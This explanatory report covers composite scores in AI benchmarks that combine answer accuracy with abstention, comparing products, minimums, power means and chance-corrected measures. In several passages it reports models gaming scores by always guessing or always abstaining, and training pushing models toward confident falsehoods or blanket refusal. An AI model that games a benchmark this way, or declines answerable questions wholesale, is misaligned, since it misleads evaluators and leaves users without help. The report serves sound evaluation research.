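# Non-compensatory composite scores in AI evaluation: combining answer accuracy and abstention by product or minimum

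## What problem are these scores meant to solve?

Developers and outside testers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Some benchmarks measure both whether a system gives the right answer when there is one and whether it declines to answer when there is none. Each ability gets its own score, and anyone who wants to rank many systems has to combine the two into one number, called a composite score. If the scores are averaged, a system that fails completely at one ability still gets credit for the other. To avoid this, some designers multiply the two scores or take the lower one. Rules that limit or prevent a high score on one ability from making up for a low score on the other are called non-compensatory.

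Most of these systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, with "I don't know" as the plainest form. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, also counts replies that express uncertainty or point out what is missing from the question. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, abstaining means not carrying out the action.

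Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, whose owner asks how much to give her. This question is an unanswerable item because the dose can't be determined without the dog's weight, and the right response is to ask for it. If the owner adds that the dog weighs 10 kg, the question becomes an answerable item with the answer 50 mg.

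The survey by Wen and colleagues sorts a model's responses to a mixed set of items into five counts:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable item | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unanswerable item | (impossible) | N₄ | N₅ |

The answer score, *a* = N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃), is the share of answerable items that the model answers correctly. The abstention score, *b* = N₅ / (N₄ + N₅), is the share of unanswerable items on which it abstains. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 answerable items correctly, answers 20 wrongly and leaves 10 unanswered. It also abstains on 30 of 50 unanswerable items. Then *a* is 0.70 and *b* is 0.60.

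*b* is easily confused with the abstention rate, the share of all items on which the model abstains (here 40 out of 150, or 27%). A high abstention rate may be good or bad, depending on which items the model declined. Published definitions of "abstention recall" also vary. Kirichenko and colleagues' definition matches *b*, while the formula in Wen and colleagues' survey adds N₂ to the denominator, on the view that a model should also have abstained on answerable items it got wrong. Under that formula, the same model scores 30 out of 70, or 43%.

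### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

The main result reported is usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it names a date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whereas saying "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than one that abstains.

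Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. (A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.) A grader is binary if it gives every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. The test-taker does not know which response earns the 1 but has beliefs about it, which the proof represents as a probability distribution over possible graders. Every possible grader gives a 1 to at least one non-abstaining response, so the probabilities that the various responses are correct add up to at least 1. Since the list of responses is finite, at least one of them has a probability above zero, and giving it has a positive expected score. Abstaining has an expected score of 0, so it is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes.

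The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls the proof trivial, and it is, but it is useful because it assumes so little. It holds even for a model that can search the web, whenever the search fails to settle the question. It does assume that some answer earns the mark and that abstaining never does, so it doesn't apply to items where declining is the correct response and earns credit. This is the reason to include unanswerable items in a benchmark.

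Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards (public rankings of models) as of mid-2025. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may well score lower than a partly invented answer. The sample is small, and Kalai and colleagues chose the evaluations for their influence. They also note that, outside the headline rankings, many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, list "I don't know" as the correct answer.

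As its example, the paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, often abstains, while o4-mini almost never does. OpenAI had published a similar comparison in 2025, based on an earlier run, that showed the same pattern but not exactly the same figures.

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
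| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

In both runs, o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But in the 2026 run it also gave 3.7 times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When it answered, it was right about 21% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini, so few people looking up a fact would choose it.

### Why abstention alone rewards silence

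The abstention score has the opposite defect. It covers only unanswerable items, so a model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience and reports each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model that never answers has a rate of zero. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page from earlier in 2026, the lowest rate of any model, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The firm noted in May that this model declines most questions. Its larger sibling, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted only 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all questions correctly. That leaves roughly 21 wrong answers among every 92 responses that were not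 correct, and hence a "non-hallucination rate" of 78%. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy next to the hallucination rate, but a reader who looks only at the rate cannot tell a model with sound judgment from one that knows very little and declines most questions.

Agents can likewise score well by doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests, includes some deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that a trivial agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the grading counts inaction on an impossible task as success. The opposite fault is more common. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), most tool-use benchmarks score whether the agent reaches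 the goal, and few systematically reward it for stopping when it should.

Gaming a score means raising it without improving the ability it is meant to measure. The crudest way is a constant policy, where the model always answers or always abstains, whatever the item. A model can game accuracy by always answering, and the abstention score by always abstaining.

### Why this matters beyond measurement

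Developers use scores to choose training data, designs and algorithms, and later to decide which model to release, so a misleading score affects how models are built as well as how leaderboard readers judge them. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist although methods for reducing them exist. They tried one such method, a simple consistency check, on four leading models. It reduced wrong answers in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would fall in accuracy rankings. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same point when it launched AA-Omniscience, saying that grading without a penalty for errors gives models, and the labs that train them, an incentive to attempt every question.

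For released models, this argument rests on incentives, and nobody has measured how much of the problem is due to leaderboards. Experiments that use the scoring rule as the training signal provide firmer evidence. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model produces a group of responses to each question, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that under a right-or-wrong reward, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" receive the same score, so training does not favour abstention over a falsehood.

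Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small open models on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 32.5% of questions when a prompt invited it to. After training it abstained on none, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also stopped abstaining, from a starting rate of 6.0%, but its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got so many more questions right. A right-or-wrong reward therefore seems to eliminate abstention, though it does not always increase wrong answers.

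Gao and colleagues then tried a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and had the opposite problem. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, so abstaining earns more than the group average. In pilot runs, the models often ended up abstaining on every question, at which point all responses earn the same reward and learning stops. The results were less extreme in the full comparison, where Llama abstained on 53.6% of questions and got 34.9% right, while Qwen abstained on 83.0% and got 11.9% right. Training can thus drift towards always answering or always abstaining even when nobody is trying to game the score.

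The effect also occurs with questions that have no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested four models before and after standard reinforcement training and found that all four refused unanswerable questions less often afterward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable maths problems fell from 0.30 to 0.08. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than their counterparts without it. All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the effects may not be the same size in current ones.

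### Two reasons to abstain

So far "should have abstained" has covered two different situations. A question may have no answer, like the one about the dog of unstated weight, or it may have an answer that this particular model does not know. Wen and colleagues treat these as separate grounds for abstention, the answerability of the query and the knowledge of the model. (They add a third, human values, which covers refusing harmful requests and is a different subject.)

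Whether a question has an answer depends mostly on the question itself, so a test author can label it once and use that label for every model. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish several kinds of unanswerable question. Some have underspecified context and would become answerable if someone supplied the missing detail, as with the dog's weight. Some have unknown answers and would stay unanswerable whatever details were added. Others rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Better models will not eliminate such questions, which OpenAI gives as a reason accuracy will never reach 100% in real use.

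Models differ in which answers they know. A model should state a person's birthday if it has learned it and decline otherwise. No label fixed in advance can account for this difference, so a tester has to probe each model. Gao and colleagues sample several responses to a question and count it as one the model can answer if at least one response is correct. Some cases are borderline. For example, AbstentionBench counts a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the model's training data ended, although a person with current information could answer it.

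The abstention score *b* covers only items that have no answer. When a model declines an answerable item because it does not know the answer, the response falls under N₃, which *a* treats exactly like N₂, the wrong answers, so neither score gives credit for admitting ignorance. On an item that the model can recognise as answerable, guessing still improves the expected score, as Kalai and colleagues prove, and no way of combining *a* and *b* will change that. SimpleQA's questions all have answers, so *b* is not defined for it. For answerable items, the usual remedy is to deduct points for each wrong answer and score abstention as zero. Kalai and colleagues would state the penalty in the question itself.

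For a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable items, *a* and *b* together expose both constant policies, since a model that always answers has a *b* of zero and one that always abstains has an *a* of zero. But ranking models on a single scale requires combining the two scores. Artificial Analysis faced a version of this problem with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate another 5%, added as separate components. A model that declined every question would get none of the 10% and all of the 5%. Whether abstention alone should earn that credit is part of deciding how to combine the two components.

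## What does "non-compensatory" mean, and does a product qualify?

The usual ways of combining *a* and *b* are all averages of one kind or another. The everyday average, the arithmetic mean, belongs to a family that mathematicians call power means. For two components of equal weight, the power mean with exponent *p* is:

Mₚ = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. At *p* = 0 the formula has no value, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches √(ab), the geometric mean. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower of the two components. A model with an answer score of 0.9 and an abstention score of 0.1 gets these results:

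| Mean | *p* | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Geometric | 0 | √(0.9 × 0.1) | 0.30 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) | 0.18 |
| Minimum | −∞ | lower of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 |

A model with 0.5 on both components scores 0.50 in every row, because all power means give the same score when the components are equal. When the components differ, a lower exponent gives a lower score and so penalizes the imbalance more.

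The harmonic mean divides by each component, so a zero needs special treatment. Designers can define the score as zero or replace the zero component with a tiny positive number. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines scores for ten cognitive abilities and tries the method on GPT-4 and GPT-5. It uses a floor of 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 100. With two components, the floor has little effect, since a model with 90 and 0 gets a geometric mean of about 0.01. With ten components, nine at 90 and one at zero, the geometric mean is about 14, and raising the floor to 0.001 would double it.

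### Product and geometric mean

Some designers leave out the square root and just multiply, which gives the model in the table a score of 0.09. This doesn't change the ranking, because the product is the square of the geometric mean, and squaring positive numbers preserves their order. The same is true with *n* components, where the product is the *n*th power of the geometric mean. But the scores look lower. A model with 0.8 on both components has a product of 0.64, which a reader could take for a mediocre result.

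The product and the geometric mean rank models in the same order only if every model has the same number of components. A model that scores 0.5 on each of two components has a product of 0.25, while one that scores 0.5 on each of three has a product of 0.125, even though it is no weaker on any component. The rankings can also differ when scores are averaged over several benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on both components of one benchmark and 0.1 on both components of another, while a second model scores 0.6 throughout. The first model has the higher average product (0.41 against 0.36), but the second has the higher average geometric mean (0.6 against 0.5).

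The components also have to be success rates. A model that declines every question makes no errors on unanswerable items, so multiplying error rates would give it zero, the best possible score. When higher numbers are worse, the maximum replaces the minimum. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, make this switch for indices of things like poverty.

### From cut-offs to multiplication

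Psychologists were using the word by 1970, when Hillel Einhorn published a paper on "nonlinear, noncompensatory models" of decision making. One was the conjunctive rule, under which an option must meet a separate cut-off on every attribute. An employer who follows it rejects an applicant who fails the typing test, however well the interview went. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, credits Einhorn with showing that the rule suits decisions in which wrongly accepting an option has serious consequences.

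Einhorn represented the conjunctive rule with a formula that raises each attribute to a power and multiplies the results: Y = k · X₁ᵐ · X₂ⁿ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log Y = log k + m log X₁ + n log X₂, which ordinary regression can fit to people's judgments. In a footnote in *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) objected that this formula captures some of the intuition behind a conjunctive strategy but is compensatory, and should not be confused with the traditional conjunctive rule.

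An example with cut-offs shows that Birnbaum was right. Suppose a model must reach 0.5 on both components. A model with 0.5 on each passes, and its product is 0.25. A model with 0.9 and 0.3 fails on the second component, yet its product is higher, at 0.27. This can happen because ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, so the product is an additive rule on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.9. The minimum is much closer to the conjunctive rule, since a model's minimum is the highest cut-off it would meet on both components.

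The evidence that people multiply was also weak. In a 1971 study by Einhorn, the multiplicative formula correlated better than a linear one with the job rankings of 32 out of 37 people. Birnbaum constructed data that followed an additive rule exactly and found that the multiplicative formula still correlated better, at 0.998 against 0.933.

### Fishburn's strict definition

*Noncompensatory Preferences* (Fishburn, 1976) defines the term exactly. Preferences are noncompensatory if the preference between any two options depends only on which attributes the first is better on and which the second is better on. How much better an option is on any attribute makes no difference.

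Neither the product nor the minimum meets this definition, as two pairs of models show:

| Model X (*a*, *b*) | Model Y (*a*, *b*) | Products | Minimums | Winner by both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 and 0.25 | 0.1 and 0.5 | Y |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.36 and 0.15 | 0.4 and 0.3 | X |

In both rows X is better at answering and Y is better at abstaining, so the lists are identical and the same side should win both times. The minimum also breaks Fishburn's condition that an option better on one attribute and equal on the rest should always win. It gives 0.3 both to a model with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and to a model with scores of 0.4 and 0.3.

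*Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) describes two rules that ignore how much better one option is than another on an attribute. Under simple majority, the option that is better on more attributes wins. A lexicographic rule ranks the attributes by importance and selects the option that is better on the most important attribute where the two differ.

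Simple majority is of little use with two components, because two models tie whenever each leads on one. These ties also don't produce a consistent ranking. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 ties with a model with 0.5 and 0.5, which ties with a model with 0.8 and 0.05. Yet the first model beats the third on both components, so no single number per model can reproduce these results.

Fishburn proved that noncompensatory preferences must be lexicographic if they form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, and every attribute has at least three levels that people would rank one above another. A composite score always produces a consistent ranking, so under the strict definition, the only non-compensatory composite score is one that ranks models by one component and uses the other to break ties.

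Lexicographic ranking is a bad fit for benchmarks that test both answering and abstention. With the answer score first, a model with *a* = 0.71 and *b* = 0 would rank above a model with *a* = 0.70 and *b* = 0.95, which the designers want to prevent. A weighted sum with very unequal weights can produce the same ranking, so it can satisfy the strict definition even though the product cannot. On a benchmark with 100 answerable items, for example, ranking by *a* + 0.005*b* gives exactly the lexicographic order, because even a perfect abstention score adds less than one more correct answer.

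Decision theorists have since revised the definition. Denis Bouyssou's *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (1986; MCDM stands for multi-criteria decision making) contains four versions, which differ in how they treat attributes on which two options are equal. According to a reviewer, Bouyssou apparently wanted to place every combining rule on a scale of "compensatoriness" but remained far from that goal. The exponent *p* is such a scale, but only for power means. Bouyssou and Pirlot later pointed out that the 1976 definition is too narrow to cover some rules that ignore the size of a lead, such as one that requires an option to be better on more than half of all attributes.

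### The looser use

People who build composite indicators, which rank countries or regions on statistics such as income and life expectancy, use the word more freely. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines compensability as the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on some criteria with a sufficiently large advantage on another. A rule is non-compensatory if it allows no such trade-off.

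The product also fails this test. If a model scores 0.9 and 0.1 on the two components and the second score falls to 0.095, raising the first to about 0.947 keeps the product at 0.09. The OECD therefore advises against both the arithmetic and the geometric mean when a gain on one dimension must never offset a loss on another. But elsewhere it calls the geometric mean an "in-between solution" and recommends it to anyone who wants "some degree" of non-compensability.

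Its example has two countries, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and one with 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its 1s to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%. The same one-unit gain raises the second country's by only 4%. High values can still offset a very low one, but they have to be much higher than they would under an arithmetic mean.

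With two components, the minimum passes the OECD's test. Suppose a model is ahead of a rival on *a* and behind on *b*. If its *b* is higher than the rival's *a*, it wins with any lead on *a*. Otherwise, no lead on *a* is large enough for it to win. The size of the lead never changes the result, so a larger lead on *a* cannot make up for a lower *b*.

Unlike many country statistics, the benchmark scores *a* and *b* cannot exceed 1, so their product can never be higher than the weaker of the two. This makes the product considerably stricter than the word "compensatory" suggests. A model with *b* below 0.25 cannot beat a model that scores 0.5 on both, even if it answers every answerable item correctly. Under the arithmetic mean, it could win with a *b* of 0.01.

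Part of the dispute is only about words, because researchers label the same formulas differently. Mazziotta and Pareto call the minimum non-compensatory and the geometric and harmonic means "partially compensatory". Fourati calls the geometric mean "moderately non-compensatory" and the harmonic mean "strongly non-compensatory".

The scale of the components matters more than whether a product is called non-compensatory. Mazziotta and Pareto compare Italian regions on five indicators of well-being, each rescaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Valle d'Aosta has a poor value of 89.4 for life expectancy, but the arithmetic mean of its five indicators is 101.2 and the geometric mean is 101.0, so multiplying instead of adding barely changes the result. This is because all the values are far from zero, and multiplication greatly lowers an unbalanced score only when a component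 is close to zero. Scores such as *a* and *b* often are, so the choice of rule matters much more for them.

Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019), in *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators*, think the term "non-compensatory" is used too loosely, but they also find the strict definition too restrictive, since letting one component dominate defeats the purpose of a composite. Their compromise is to compare every pair of options, note only which is better on each component, and turn the results into a score. One such rule is the Borda count, which can be computed as the number of component-by-component comparisons an option wins minus the number it loses.

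A Borda score depends on what else is being ranked. In an OECD example, four countries ranked on seven indicators receive 13, 12, 11 and 6 Borda points. Removing the last country reverses the order of the other three. Adding one weak model to a leaderboard could similarly change which model comes first. The OECD describes the Borda count as fully compensatory, while Greco and colleagues present it as a model of non-compensation.

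This report uses "non-compensatory" in its loose sense, for both the product, which limits offsetting, and the minimum, which prevents it. "Partially compensatory" would be more exact for the product, and a decision theorist would call it compensatory.

### Softer alternatives

Fourati considers the minimum too blunt for most purposes, because the score rises only when the weakest component improves. His own measure averages the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1, so he doesn't have to choose one. For components of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives about 0.32.

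The Mazziotta–Pareto index is the arithmetic mean M minus a penalty for imbalance, S²/M, where S is the standard deviation of the components. For 0.9 and 0.1, M is 0.5 and S is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.32 and the score is 0.18. With two components *a* and *b*, the index always equals the harmonic mean, because M² − S² equals *ab* and so M − S²/M equals *ab*/M. The two can differ only with three or more components.

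The usual form of the index also first rescales the indicators to an average of 100, which makes the penalty mild. For example, values of 110 and 90 give 99. Mazziotta and Pareto (2018) report that the Italian and Mexican statistical institutes have used an adjusted version to measure well-being. They describe this version as "non-compensatory (or partially compensatory)", which shows how loosely the terms are used.

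An ordered weighted average sorts the components before weighting them, so the larger weight always goes to the lower score. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.26. Unlike the product, this average stays above zero when only one component is zero. Equal weights give the arithmetic mean, and a weight of 1 on the lower score gives the minimum.

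A designer can also leave open how much offsetting to allow. Mazziotta and Pareto propose publishing a range from the minimum to the arithmetic mean, which for 0.9 and 0.1 runs from 0.1 to 0.5. In their data, Calabria's whole range lies above Sicily's, so Calabria ranks higher at any degree of offsetting between the two extremes. Liguria has a higher minimum than Valle d'Aosta but a lower arithmetic mean, so their order depends on how much offsetting the reader accepts.

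Setting a pass mark restores the original conjunctive rule. A benchmark might require an abstention score of at least 0.5 and then rank the models that pass by their answer scores. A model below the mark is excluded however high its answer score, and abstaining better than the mark requires does not improve a model's rank. Whoever sets the mark has to justify its exact position, because a small difference in abstention can decide whether a model is ranked at all. With 50 unanswerable items, a model that abstains on 25 enters the ranking and one that abstains on 24 does not.

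## How do the rules score a model that always answers or always abstains?

Suppose a model gets 80% of the answerable items right when it attempts every question. Its developer could make it answer everything, abstain on everything, or answer only when a coin tossed for each question lands heads. The coin toss halves the model's answer score to 0.4 and gives it an abstention score of 0.5. The table compares these three policies with an unbalanced model that bases its decision to answer on the question, though not very skilfully.

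| Policy | *a* | *b* | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.444 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Unbalanced model | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The arithmetic mean gives a higher score to a model that always abstains than to one that always answers, because the first scores 100% on abstention while the second scores only 80% on answering. The model that always abstains would score 0.50 even if it could not answer any question correctly.

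The product, minimum and harmonic mean all give zero to a model that always answers and to one that always abstains, but they rank the coin flip and the unbalanced model differently. The product scores the unbalanced model slightly higher. The minimum scores the coin flip clearly higher, and the harmonic mean scores it higher by 0.002.

The coin flip shouldn't win, because the unbalanced model can partly distinguish answerable items from unanswerable ones. If it is right on 80% of the answerable items it attempts, it must be attempting 75% of the answerable items and only 65% of the unanswerable ones. A developer who wanted an abstention score of 0.5 could withhold another 23% of its answers at random, which would give an answer score of 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the coin flip. The coin flip has the higher minimum only because its two scores are closer together.

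The product can also rank a model that partly distinguishes answerable from unanswerable items below the coin. On the same assumption, a model with scores of 0.70 and 0.25 attempts 87.5% of answerable items and 75% of unanswerable ones. This 12.5-point gap is wider than the unbalanced model's, yet the product is 0.175, below the coin's 0.20. Both rules penalize models that always answer or always abstain, but neither guarantees that a model with some ability to tell the two kinds of item apart will outrank one with none.

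### The score to beat

A content-blind policy, such as a coin flip, decides whether to answer without regard to the item. Suppose a model gets a share *A* of answerable items right when it attempts all of them. If it follows a content-blind policy that attempts a share *q* of items, its answer score is *Aq* and its abstention score is 1 − *q*.

The product is *Aq*(1 − *q*), which is largest when *q* is one half. The best possible product is therefore *A*/4, which a model achieves by flipping a fair coin to decide whether to answer.

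For the minimum, the answer score rises with *q* while the abstention score falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. Setting *Aq* = 1 − *q* gives *q* = 1/(1 + *A*) and a score of *A*/(1 + *A*). With *A* = 0.8, the best policy answers 56% of items and scores 0.444, slightly more than the fair coin does.

The same kind of calculation gives 2*A*/(1 + √*A*)² for the harmonic mean. For the arithmetic mean, the best content-blind policy is to abstain on everything, which scores 0.50 whatever *A* is.

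| *A* | Best product | Best minimum | Best harmonic mean | Best arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A composite score means little without this figure. A model with *A* = 0.8 would get a product of 0.20 by tossing a coin to decide whether to answer, but that is twice what a model with *A* = 0.4 could get the same way. Minimums are even easier to misread, because 0.44 looks like a middling score but could come from abstaining at random. The bottom row also explains the 25% limit that *AgentAbstain* gives for random policies.

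A model that scores above *A*/4 on the product or above *A*/(1 + *A*) on the minimum must be telling answerable and unanswerable items apart, unless it was lucky in the sample of questions. This is because *a*/*A* + *b* equals 1 for any content-blind policy, but is greater than 1 for a model that passes either threshold. If the product is above *A*/4, then *a*/*A* times *b* is above 1/4, and two positive numbers whose product is above 1/4 add up to more than 1. If the minimum is above *A*/(1 + *A*), then *a*/*A* is above 1/(1 + *A*) and *b* is above *A*/(1 + *A*), so their sum is also more than 1.

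A model that scores below 0.444 may have no judgment, or it may have some but answer too often or too rarely. The unbalanced model, for example, does discriminate, but its minimum is 0.35.

To find *A*, a tester has to rerun the answerable items with abstention forbidden, because the ordinary results give only a range. The model from the first section answered 70 of 100 answerable items correctly and 20 wrongly, and declined 10. It could have got anywhere from none to all of those 10 right, so its *A* lies between 0.70 and 0.80. The best content-blind scores are then at most 0.20 by product and 0.44 by minimum, well below the model's own 0.42 and 0.60. For a model that declines most answerable items, the range is too wide to be useful.

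If a model's *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, it must be discriminating between questions, because no content-blind policy can exceed 1. This test doesn't require *A*, but it misses weaker discrimination, such as that of the unbalanced model, whose scores add up to 0.95.

### Correcting for chance

Another solution is to build the correction into the score. The chance-corrected sum, *a*/*A* + *b* − 1, gives zero to every content-blind policy, including always answering and always abstaining. A model that abstains on every unanswerable item and loses no correct answers gets 1. In the opening example, the unbalanced model gets 0.75 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.10, which ranks it above the other three policies.

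The formula closely resembles Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. J is sensitivity (the share of ill patients the test detects) plus specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) minus 1. For a benchmark with unanswerable items, sensitivity is the share of answerable items the model attempts, and specificity is *b*.

J differs from the chance-corrected sum because it counts every attempt, right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 answerable items correctly and declines the 20 it would have got wrong. It has lost no correct answers, so *a*/*A* is 1, but its sensitivity is 0.80 because it attempted only 80 items. If *b* is 0.5, the chance-corrected sum is 0.5 and J is 0.3. J is the better choice if the benchmark tests only whether a model can recognise a question with no answer, but the chance-corrected sum is fairer if a model may also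 decline because it doesn't know the answer.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (1 + J)/2. It ranks models exactly as J does, but gives both constant policies 0.5 instead of zero. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, used it for small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and predict whether a passage answers a question. In an early trial, they trained some classifiers on unanswerable questions with the passage deleted. Their balanced accuracy was 1.000 when the unanswerable test questions also had blank passages, but fell to 0.500, the same as a constant policy, when those questions came with real passages.

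The geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity is zero for a model that always answers or always abstains, and 0.50 for a fair coin. The unbalanced model scores √(0.75 × 0.35), or about 0.51. This measure has the same weakness as the product, since a model that discriminates but answers far too often can still score below the coin.

The chance-corrected sum is an arithmetic mean with different weights. If the abstention score has a weight of *A*/(1 + *A*), which is 0.444 in the example, and the answer score has the rest, every content-blind policy scores 0.444 and the unbalanced model scores 0.489. Averaging therefore does not in itself favor always abstaining. But the right weight depends on *A*, which differs between models, so no fixed weight can work for a whole leaderboard.

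Correcting for chance removes most of the information about how much a model knows. A model that knows 10% of the answers, gives all of them and abstains on every unanswerable item gets a chance-corrected sum of 1.0, and so does an equally careful model that knows 90%. Their products are 0.1 and 0.9. The chance-corrected sum is therefore a good check on whether a model is discriminating, but a poor way to choose which model to use.

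### Averages that rewarded inaction

Near-constant policies appear in published results. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Each model received passages retrieved by a search, and a question counted as unanswerable if the search had missed the evidence. Unlike the "balanced accuracy" above, the paper's metric of that name is the plain average of *a* and *b*, so it still gives 0.5 to a model that always abstains but only *A*/2 to one that always answers.

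| Model | *a* | *b* | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustAlign-8B | 0.097 | 0.976 | 0.536 | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.706 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.22 |
| ARENA-8B | 0.692 | 0.004 | 0.348 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

TrustAlign-8B answers fewer than one in ten answerable questions correctly, but it has the highest average of the three. The product and the minimum both put Llama3-8B-Instruct first. Zhao and colleagues describe TrustAlign as overly conservative. They also report accuracy over all 1,451 questions, which is 25% for TrustAlign-8B and 64% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. TrustAlign-8B does poorly on this measure because 1,200 of the questions are answerable.

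Most benchmarks pool the questions in this way instead of averaging *a* and *b*. A model that always abstains then scores the share of questions that are unanswerable, which can be large. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes 53,775 questions crowdworkers wrote to look answerable from the accompanying paragraph when they were not. An answer to an answerable question gets an F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining gets 1 and anything else gets 0.

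In the test set, 4,332 of 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100. The best of the three systems tested in the paper scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5. Rajpurkar and colleagues published the always-abstain baseline and pointed out that the systems' scores were closer to it than to the human score. Without that baseline, a reader could easily measure progress from zero and think the best system was two thirds of the way to a perfect score.

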